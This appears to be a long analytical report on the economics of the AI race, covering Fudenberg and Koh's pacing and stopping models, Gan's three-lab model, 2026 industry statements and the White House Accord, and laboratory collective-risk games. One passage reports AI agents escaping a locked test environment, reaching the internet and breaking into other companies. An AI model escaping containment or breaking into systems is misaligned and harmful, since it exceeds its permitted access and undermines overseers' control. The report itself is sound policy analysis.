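In most of the models so far, each racer chooses only once, so the models cannot show how rivals respond when a company leaves a deal. In September 2026, after public calls for AI companies to slow down together, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published a model in which two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Each firm can race or pace, and pacing means developing its systems only as fast as safety work advances.

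### How the model works

Each firm raises its capability at a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1, and systems at or below the threshold are safe. A firm that paces stays at the threshold by raising its capability at speed *g*. A firm that races raises its capability at speed 1, so it moves further above the threshold at speed 1 − *g*.

Once the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face the same hazard, λ. This is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. At a constant hazard of 0.4, the chance of a catastrophe within one unit of time is 33 per cent. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

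If a firm advances at speed *a* and its rival at speed *b*, the firm's profits grow at the rate α*a* − β*b*, so its own progress helps it and its rival's hurts it. Since α is larger than β, profits grow even when both firms advance at the same speed. Both firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Suppose the firms are level and on the threshold. If they pace together, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) without danger, and the future is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) per unit of current profit. If they race together, their profits grow at α − β, but the hazard λ acts like an extra discount rate, and the future is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth more if λ is above (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is the growth the firms give up by slowing down together.

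A firm gives up more by slowing down if its rival will race regardless. Its growth falls by (1 − *g*)α, and it gets no benefit from a slower rival. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − *g*)α.

### Three regions

These two numbers are the model's cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between them, both are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. In each case, the firms' strategies depend only on their current capabilities and the threshold's position.

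Pacing fails below the lower cutoff because a firm can guarantee itself at least the payoff of a mutual race by racing, whatever its rival does. If it races alone, it sets the frontier by itself, so it faces the same danger as in a mutual race. Its profits are at least as high, since the rival cannot go faster than full speed. If the hazard is so low that a mutual race gives the firm a higher payoff than pacing, the rival has no threat that would hold it back.

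The middle region resembles Grace's stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3, *g* is 0.5, and the hazard is equivalent to a constant 0.9. The leader's capability is 0.1 ahead. If the laggard will race whatever happens, the leader races too, because racing straight away earns it 0.345 per unit of current profit, while slowing down until the laggard catches up and then racing again earns it 0.340. But if the leader could count on the laggard to pace after catching up, slowing down would earn it 0.370.

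Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains from slowing down even if the laggard keeps racing. It loses some of its lead, but the time it spends in safety is worth more.

Firms might also base their behaviour on the whole history of the race, for example by pacing until someone cheats and then racing forever. Economists call such plans a subgame-perfect equilibrium if following them is in each firm's interest at every point, including after someone has cheated. Even with such plans, firms that start level cannot sustain permanent pacing below the lower cutoff. If *r* + λ is also above (α² + β²)/(α − β), every subgame-perfect equilibrium from a level start is a permanent race. This is because each firm can guarantee itself the racing payoff, and under that condition any other course gives the two firms less in total.

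The extra condition holds only if firms are impatient. With α = 2 and β = 1, *r* + λ must be above 5, so if the hazard λ is 0.4, the discount rate *r* must be above 4.6. If *r* is 3, permanent pacing is still impossible, but the theorem does not rule out looser kinds of cooperation.

One looser kind of settlement is taking turns, which shows that a settlement between firms need not be safe. In the middle region, if *r* + λ is below α, both firms can earn more by having one race while the other waits, and then swapping, than by pacing. This is because a firm's profits grow especially fast while its rival stands still. The arrangement endangers everyone whenever the racing firm is above the threshold, but the firms accept that danger because the arrangement is profitable.

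### Less danger or faster safety progress

In this model, alignment research can lower λ, so that a system of a given capability above the threshold is less likely to cause a catastrophe. It can also raise *g*, so that people learn sooner how to make more capable systems safe. These changes have opposite effects on pacing, as the following calculation shows for a constant hazard with α = 2, β = 1 and *r* = 3.

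| | λ = 0.8, *g* = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, *g* = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, *g* = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower cutoff | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Upper cutoff | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Payoff from pacing together | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Payoff from racing together | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Can pacing last? | Yes | No | Yes |

Halving the hazard makes the firms switch from pacing to racing. They had been running no risk, but now run a 33 per cent risk of catastrophe in the first unit of time, and because they never stop racing, a catastrophe is eventually certain. If *g* also rises to 0.7, the firms keep pacing, because they can grow almost as fast safely as they could by racing.

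Pacing can last if the ratio λ/(1 − *g*), the hazard divided by the speed at which a racing firm gets ahead of safety, is at least α − β. If λ halves, researchers would have to halve 1 − *g* to offset it completely, which here means raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75. At a hazard of 0.1, pacing needs a *g* of at least 0.9. As the hazard approaches zero, pacing survives only if safety work nearly keeps up with an all-out race, and by then the firms give up very little by pacing.

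If the hazard increases with distance from the threshold, faster safety work also makes racing less dangerous, because it keeps racers closer to safety. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety work still favours pacing on balance, as long as the hazard does not rise ever more steeply with distance. When the hazard increases with distance, patient firms are also more willing to pace than impatient ones, because they give more weight to the greater dangers later in a race. When the hazard is constant, patience does not affect the cutoffs.

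### Leaders and hidden models

Pacing is easiest when the firms are level. If one is ahead, the pacing equilibrium requires it to stay at the threshold while the laggard races to catch up. The leader therefore has to give up its whole lead, which it does only if the lead is small. Either firm can also cheat by developing a system in secret.

To study secrecy, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a system and deploying it. Each firm sees only what its rival has deployed, so a firm can race unnoticed for the length of the delay. Its rival starts racing only when the first result appears, and by then the firm that raced first has a lasting lead. The table gives the largest lead a leader would give up and the longest delay at which pacing can last, both calculated from the model's formulas with the same α, β and *r* as before.

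| Hazard | Speed of safety work | Largest lead given up | Longest delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | Any | Any |

The time unit has no calendar meaning, so only the proportions are informative. Cutting the hazard by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, shortens the longest tolerable delay by three quarters. Even where pacing is still possible, then, disclosure must be quicker if the race is safer. The fourth row qualifies the previous table. When the hazard falls to 0.4 and *g* rises to 0.7, pacing survives, but the longest tolerable delay is half what it was at the start. If safety work speeds up and the hazard stays at 0.8, pacing survives any delay, because even secret racing is no longer worthwhile.

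The lead column supports the suspicion that, as safety improves, the likely winner is the first to be tempted to stop pacing. With a lead of 0.1, the leader earns 35 per cent more than the laggard. Such a leader stops pacing once the hazard falls below about 0.70, while two evenly matched firms would keep pacing until it reached 0.5. A negotiator who watched only the average firm would therefore miss when the deal failed.

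Starting late also makes firms less willing to pause. Suppose the firms are level with each other but already above the threshold, so that they would have to pause until safety work caught up. At a hazard of 0.8, they prefer to keep racing if the pause would last more than about 0.1 time units. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about 0.04. This is an argument for agreeing on a pace before capability gets far ahead of safety.

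OpenAI said it spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, which suggests that delays of some months are not new. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers clearly addressed what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. One predicted that companies would train a large model, never release it, and sell cheaper models derived from it, in which case the delay would never end. Interviewees also mentioned pressures against secrecy, including commercial pressure, leaks and a habit of boasting.

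A company can internally use a model it also sells to the public, which rivals can then study. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore distinguishes internally deployed models from unreleased ones, whose capabilities may be especially hard for outsiders to judge. The unreleased models are the ones that matter for pacing, but existing rules cover them incompletely. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), some internal systems escape obligations altogether because the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is unclear.

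Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by giving an outside evaluator such as METR a view of their research. They probably understate the need for this, because in the version of their model with a delay, only deployed systems are dangerous and a hidden system doesn't speed up its owner's research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that companies' internal use of their best systems affects how fast later systems arrive. If so, a firm that cheats in secret would gain more than it does in their model.

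### If stopping is permanent

Two months before the pacing model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a starker choice in *Racing to Ruin*. Two firms advance at full speed until they stop, and they can never start again. The model has no rising safety threshold. Stopping removes the danger, and the firms keep earning from what they have already built.

Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops, profits work as in the pacing model, and the hazard grows at a steady percentage rate as the technology advances. Both firms then stop when the hazard reaches α. If α is 2 and the hazard grows at a rate of 1 from a starting value of 0.5, they stop after 1.39 time units, and the total chance of a catastrophe is 78 per cent. If alignment research halves the hazard at every level of capability, they stop after 2.08 units, and the chance is 83 per cent. These figures are calculated from the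 paper's stopping rule. The total risk rises because the firms take longer to reach the same hazard, and the extra time exposed to it outweighs the benefit of the research. If the percentage growth rate itself increased as the technology advanced, the total risk could fall instead.

The conclusion reverses if the systems that firms have already built stay dangerous after development stops. Stopping then only keeps the danger from increasing, so firms respond to how fast the hazard is growing and ignore how high it is. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in this case, adding the same amount to the hazard at every stage prolongs the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have "nothing left to lose".

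For example, if α = 0.5, *r* = 0.1 and the hazard starts at 0.05 and grows at a rate of 1, the firms stop within 0.69 time units. Adding a constant hazard of 0.1 raises that limit to 1.39. Alignment work that removed the constant hazard by making existing systems safer would therefore strengthen restraint, but work that made the next step less dangerous would still weaken it.

Delay also matters in this model, because racing forever can be an equilibrium if news of a rival's stop takes too long to arrive. With the paper's illustrative values of *r* = 0.1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, that happens when the average delay is longer than 15 time units at a hazard of 1, or longer than 7 at a hazard of 0.6. Both models therefore imply that detection must be faster when the race is safer, although they describe different choices.

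*Racing to Ruin* adds a problem of trust, because each firm fears that its rival may be the kind that never stops, whatever its interests. Unless each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be rational, both race until the catastrophe in every equilibrium. Above that minimum probability, they can stop at once. The minimum depends heavily on the hazard. With an average delay of 2.5 time units and the other values unchanged, it is 8 per cent when the hazard is 1 and 41 per cent when the hazard is 0.6. Two firms that barely trust each other could therefore stop a very dangerous race but fail to stop a somewhat safer one.

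Faster detection can make this worse at first, and help only once the delay is short enough. If a suspicious firm would quickly learn that its rival had stopped, it loses little by racing on until it has confirmed this. If both firms do that, neither stops. In an example with trust at about 8 per cent and a hazard of 1, the firms can agree to stop together if the average delay is above 2.3 time units. Between 2.3 and 0.56 units, every equilibrium is a race to catastrophe. Below 0.56, a firm can justify stopping first, because a rational rival will notice and follow soon enough. In *Import AI 468*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) took the main conclusion to be that "avoiding death runs on the ability to trust other firms". Modest improvements in inspection may therefore help less than hoped, most likely between rivals who have little else to rely on.

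### Safety work, more firms and the public's losses

The pacing model takes *g*, the speed at which safety advances, as given, so safety improves even if both firms stand still. In reality, someone has to do the research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model. To keep the last model within a proposed monthly limit on risk, that knowledge must cut that model's hazard by a factor of about 57. So *g* depends on how much safety research firms do, and since a higher *g* helps both firms in the pacing model, each has some reason to leave the research to the other.

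It matters even more whether safety work slows when capability work does, as some advocates of racing claim. At a hazard of 0.8, pacing beats racing only if the threshold keeps rising at 0.2 or more while the firms hold back. If it rose at only 0.1, pacing would be worth 0.345 and racing 0.357. An agreement that limits capability would then have to protect or pay for safety research, because otherwise it would remove the reason to sign it.

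The model also assumes that the firms agree on the hazard. If they disagreed, the more optimistic firm would determine whether they race. If the true hazard is 0.8 but one firm comes to believe it is 0.4, that firm expects to gain from racing and stops pacing. Its rival then has to race too, because 0.8 is below the upper cutoff of 1. An overstated claim of progress on alignment can therefore end pacing just as real progress can, but without making anyone safer.

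*Racing to Ruin* extends its argument for stopping to any number of firms, provided they can all see one another, since each knows that the others will see it stop and follow. But a firm's doubts about its rivals add up as their number grows. A firm that is 90 per cent sure of each of five rivals, and treats them as independent, is only 59 per cent sure of all five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers or a cautious public project can help in some circumstances.

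Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models leave out the public's losses. Their firms count only their own lost profits, although a catastrophe would hurt everyone else too. This omission is realistic for predicting what firms will do, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats harm to others as one of three separate reasons why firms race when they should not, along with impatience and the contest for profits. But it means that the cutoffs can't be used to judge when pacing is worth having. At a hazard of 0.4, the firms in the worked example prefer racing to pacing by 0.42 to 0.40, and almost any weight on other people's lives would reverse that preference.

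A government could use a levy to charge the firms for some of this cost in advance, since nobody can collect damages after an extinction. The levy would have to rise as the race became safer, because the firms would have less reason of their own to hold back. In the worked example with *g* = 0.5, a levy of 4 per cent on the profits of firms above the safety threshold would make pacing as attractive as racing at a hazard of 0.4. The levy would have to be 16 per cent at a hazard of 0.1, and it would approach 20 per cent as the hazard approached zero.

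## AI companies in 2026, from a call for pacing to the White House Accord

Many of the public calls for a slowdown before Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model came from people building the most powerful AI systems. By the end of September, six companies had signed a safety accord at the White House. These months give some idea of how rivals behave when they become more afraid, although AI systems were also improving quickly and the companies were raising enormous sums.

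### From the July break-ins to the accord

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By then, its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code. Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, without meaningful human oversight.

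On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had gone beyond their test environments.

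A week later, on 28 July, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces its full text. The signatories warn that automated AI research could move faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They want the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would require, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause.

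The 1,224 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz quotes an early count of 546 signatories from Anthropic (roughly 10 per cent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (roughly 3 per cent) and 199 from Google, including DeepMind (roughly 2 per cent). The percentages are based on LinkedIn headcounts. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously absent.

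In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in an essay, "An Alien Mind". He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days later, Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

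Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. He had come to believe that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". This is almost exactly what Fudenberg and Koh mean by pacing. His plan had three steps. According to Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, Anthropic committed only to the first, which was to give outside evaluators a desk, an access badge and a laptop inside the company. The other two were requests to the rest of the industry.

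On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

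The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced any way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It has no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

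### Whether better alignment would have satisfied them

Some of these calls depend on the state of alignment research. Pachocki objected to maximum speed because alignment and monitoring were not good enough, so a lab that solved both would answer his objection as he worded it. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed as Xerxes wrote that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but not whether it will keep doing so when it matters, and that "until that changes, we need the option to coordinate a slowdown". A convincing test of that kind would remove his stated reason for wanting the option.

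Other reasons for pacing would remain even if alignment were solved. Altman said on a podcast that AI companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. A perfectly obedient model that finds security flaws would still help a user who wanted to exploit them. Amodei's essay lists misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and severe economic disruption, alongside loss of control. An OpenAI employee who signed the July statement as viemccoy doubted that alignment could be solved once and for all, and expected it to need continual investment.

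In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November with a set of principles for legislation, Amodei argues that the risk from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. He thinks it is therefore wrong to compare building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. On this view, better alignment methods and restraint work together, because a tool that reveals a dangerous model is useful only if developers then stop.

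Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came closer to saying that technical progress makes slowing down unnecessary. After the White House meeting he told reporters, in remarks Duball quotes, that innovation and safety did not conflict, because companies would develop technologies to advance both. In effect, he predicted that safety work would keep up without anyone slowing down. Pachocki and Amodei had just said that it was not keeping up, and Nvidia sells chips, which a slower race might need fewer of. But Huang's confidence also shows how people might use real progress on alignment in the debate, as evidence that a speed limit is pointless.

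### Why the accord leaves speed alone

The summer fits the first half of the argument well. As the danger became more vivid, more people inside rival companies asked for coordination, including some with a great deal to lose from it. It provides no evidence about the second half, because fear never fell. The accord the companies eventually signed was much weaker than what their own scientists had asked for. xAI, the company missing in July, readily signed in September, which suggests that the accord required little of the companies that signed it.

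One explanation is that the companies never meant it. Critics of the July statement said its signatories wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit established companies, or were hyping their own products by calling them dangerous. Vonk compares Amodei to a baker warning people about his own bread. O'Callahan, who signed the statement, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signatory he knows is sincere. He suspects that people look for hidden motives because the alternative is disturbing. He is probably right about the signatories he knows, but a company can employ sincere people and still lobby for something else. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, made a stronger case by noting that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A few weeks later, OpenAI voluntarily agreed to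 hire an auditor. A voluntary audit is easier for a company to accept because it can drop the commitment without a penalty.

Investors' money also gave the companies reasons to keep going. On the day of the accord, news outlets reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who pay such prices expect growth, and a limit on the speed of AI development would reduce it.

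Another explanation is that the government did not want a limit. Trump opposes new federal AI legislation, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not. If China pulled ahead on AI, he said, "then nothing else matters". In *Racing to the Precipice*, this view corresponds to an enmity close to 1, and a government with this view gains nothing from a safer race if it loses. The July statement included a call for international tools to address the problem, whereas the accord covers only American companies.

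Public pressure may explain the accord's contents better than fear of extinction does. One of the controls is meant to stop models from hacking into systems, the same problem that had embarrassed OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI was facing a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, and on the day of the signing the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months earlier. Companies can answer that kind of criticism with auditors and board committees, without slowing down. If this explanation is right, their commitment could fade once the break-ins are no longer in the news, even if alignment has not improved.

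Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the July statement for understating the danger. He noted that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90 per cent, and said that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it immediately. He thought the signatories had chosen words that let readers imagine ordinary security problems. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but defended it, because a blunter statement would have attracted fewer signatories. The vague wording also makes the statement weak evidence of the signatories' motives, since people could sign it whether they feared extinction or only a year of serious cyberattacks.

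### Gan's three-lab model

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used a model of the AI race to analyze the accord in November. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* follows three labs through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It spends another 5 per cent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Its computing power doubles every six months no matter how fast its models improve, so a slower lab has more computing power when it reaches each stage. Cutting the share spent on capabilities from 50 to 25 per cent therefore delays the end of the period by only about four months, from 18 months to about 22.

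The hazard comes partly from using a powerful model and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both parts, and at the usual rate a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. Delay gives researchers more time to learn but also keeps people exposed for longer, and with Gan's numbers the learning outweighs the added exposure.

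A catastrophe at any of the three labs ruins them all. If they survive, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value, and all three share the other half equally. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A one-year lead over two rivals who are level with each other raises that chance from one third to 55 per cent.

One more month of delay lowers a lab's expected value by 0.25 per cent because profits arrive later, and by about 2.5 per cent because the lab is less likely to win the prize. The lab will wait only if the reduction in hazard is worth at least 2.75 per cent of its expected value. But a lab that waits alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three labs would remove by waiting together, so it will wait only if a month's delay by all three would cut the total hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points.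 Gan calls this figure the hurdle.

Under a common rule, all three labs wait, so none loses ground in the contest and each gets the full reduction in hazard. The hurdle is then only the 0.25 per cent cost of receiving profits later, which is 33 times lower than the hurdle for a lab waiting alone. A month's wait can therefore be worthwhile for the group even when no lab would benefit from waiting by itself.

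| | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75 per cent in the first row are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability, then calculated how much a head start must matter for that to be rational. The model therefore cannot prove that labs race for the prize, but it can show that impatience and the shared hazard alone would not explain a race this fast when the danger is this great.

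The common rule is extreme, because 0.06 per cent of computing power is close to a halt. Gan's labs value only what they hold at the end of the period, so the rule doesn't account for customers' wait of almost six years for the best systems or the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. A government seems more likely to impose the 12-month version, which leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

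Because the rule maximises the labs' combined expected value, even a company that cared only about its shareholders would want a limit that also bound its rivals, like the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Sceptics are right that calling for a common rule doesn't prove a company is public-spirited, but the danger would be just as real if its motive were selfish.

### How much of a safety gain the labs give back

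Gan also tested what happens when safety research becomes more productive, which is the closest his model comes to progress on alignment. He kept all the other assumptions the same and let the labs choose their speed again. The test gives an estimate of how large risk compensation is.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at unchanged speed | Labs' new research share | Risk after labs respond | Risk under a common rule |
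| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% | 4.3% |
| Doubled | 32% | 95% | 44% | 3.5% |

If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the risk at an unchanged speed falls by 12 percentage points, but the labs speed up, which adds back about 3 points. Across the three improvements, speeding up cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk. The share is highest in the middle row. When productivity doubles, the labs are already spending everything they can on capability, so they cannot offset any more of the reduction. Safety research still makes people much safer in this model, unlike in the extended version of *Racing to the Precipice*, where early progress made the race more dangerous.

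The last two columns also show how much an agreement would help. At the baseline, a common rule lowers the risk by 69 points. When safety research is twice as productive, the rule lowers it by about 40. Progress on alignment therefore weakens the case for a rule, but more than half of the rule's benefit remains even after productivity doubles. Part of the remaining benefit is due to the labs speeding up in response. If they had kept to their original speed, the benefit would have fallen to 28 points.

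Bad news about alignment does not slow the labs either. If safety research is a quarter less productive than in the baseline, they put 95 per cent of their computing power into capability and the risk rises to 89 per cent. They have less reason to wait because researchers learn less in each month of delay. The worked example was similar, in that a careful project nearly as dangerous as the race gave little reason for restraint.

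The White House Accord's auditors could make safety research more productive, or push companies to do more of it. Gan modelled the second possibility by raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent. The risk fell from 75 to 54 per cent. The labs offset part of the extra safety by moving computing power from customers to research, raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk was 4 per cent. He concludes that the accord can reduce the danger but won't slow the race, since each company still gains as much as before from speeding up. His model doesn't cover whether the auditors will do their jobs well.

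A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe is far higher than most estimates. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers find medians of 5 to 10 per cent, though those do not assume an all-out race. He therefore repeats the exercise with 25 per cent. At that level, a common rule lowers the risk by 21 points, to 4 per cent, instead of by 69 points. A racing lab's hurdle is about 7 times that of the common rule, down from 33 times.

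In the 25 per cent case, Gan again assumes that labs spend half of their computing power on capability, and recalculates how strongly a head start affects the prize. The case describes a different industry, in which the same speed is less dangerous and a weaker contest is enough to explain that speed, so it is not a forecast of what happens when alignment research succeeds. The table on safety productivity is a better guide to the effect of alignment progress, because it keeps the contest fixed and lets the labs respond. In both exercises, a common rule achieves less when the race is safer.

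The lower case also changes which remedy is most useful. At a risk of 75 per cent, removing the commercial reward for speed closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but at 25 per cent it closes only 69 per cent. Below about 12 per cent, each lab would race at least as fast as Gan assumes even if speed earned it no advantage, because it is impatient and counts only part of the danger. A government that relied on reducing competition would therefore have less effect as the technology became safer.

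### One lab's restraint against a common rule

In the model, a promise to slow down achieves little if only one of the three labs makes it. If one lab adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut their own shares only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. A milder limit of 10 per cent achieves a similar fraction. It lowers the risk to 68 per cent if one lab adopts it and to 52 per cent if all three do.

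Even this modest help from rivals depends on the size of the prize. In a nearly even race, rivals respond to one lab's small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is large enough compared with what a losing lab keeps, and by speeding up if it is smaller. Gan's numbers happen to fall exactly on the boundary, where rivals don't change their speed in response to a small slowdown and slow down only in response to a large one. OpenAI's pause in July and Anthropic's offer to host evaluators may have been worthwhile for other reasons, but neither company could count on its rivals to follow.

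A shared promise would not be self-enforcing either, because each lab could improve its odds by going faster than the common rule's slow pace. The companies may also hesitate to make such a promise because of antitrust law. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, mentioned it as an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown, and Gan cites a law firm's warning that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. Competitors who agree to hold back a product need either an antitrust exemption or a government willing to impose the limit.

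Gan finds one other way to remove the incentive to race, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research because that research would advance them all. In the model, the labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to. But real companies publish late and keep some of their work private, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals. A government that fears China as much as Bessent does would probably reject the idea for that last reason alone.

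## Laboratory games in which the shared danger is made larger or smaller

Experimenters can set the level of a shared danger, so they can test what people do when it recedes, which the events of 2026 can't show. Most of the relevant experiments come from climate research. Small groups play for real money and must cooperate to avoid a loss that would affect every member.

### A danger with a known probability

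The biologist Manfred Milinski and four co-authors introduced the standard game, the "collective-risk social dilemma", in PNAS in 2008. Each of six students starts with €40 and pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the students keep whatever they have left. If it holds less, they lose everything with a probability they have known from the start. Ten groups played at each of three probabilities.

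| Chance of loss if the group fails | Expected payoff per player if nobody pays | Payoff per player if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached €120 | Average paid in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 | €118 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 | €92 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 | €73 |

People cooperated less when the danger was smaller. At a 10 per cent risk they were right to, because the group would have had to spend €120 to avoid an expected loss of €24. At 50 per cent it would have broken even, so only the 90 per cent condition has a bargaining range. The experiment confirms the least controversial part of the argument, which is that people stop buying protection when it costs more than it is worth. If anything, the students were slow to stop, since the groups facing a 10 per cent risk still paid in €73 for nothing.

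When the risk is between 50 and 90 per cent, cooperation is still worthwhile, but it takes more trust as the risk falls. Suppose a player must choose once between paying €20 and paying nothing, and the group succeeds only if everyone pays. At a risk of 90 per cent, paying is the better choice if the player sees at least an 11 per cent chance that all the others will pay. That threshold rises to 43 per cent at a risk of 70 per cent, and to 67 per cent at a risk of 60 per cent. Milinski's group didn't test any risk between 50 and 90 per cent, so the experiment doesn't show whether cooperation fades gradually as the danger falls or holds until it stops being worthwhile.

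A newer experiment gives some indication, although it varied how much groups had to contribute to avoid the danger and kept the danger itself fixed. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play online in groups of five. Each player started with 40 tokens, and a group that missed its target was certain to lose 90 per cent of what its members had left. With a target of 100 tokens, a player who contributed a fair share kept 20 if the group succeeded, compared with 4 if nobody contributed, and all 25 groups succeeded. With a target of 150, a player who contributed a fair share kept only 10, which is still much better than 4, but only 16 of 25 groups succeeded.

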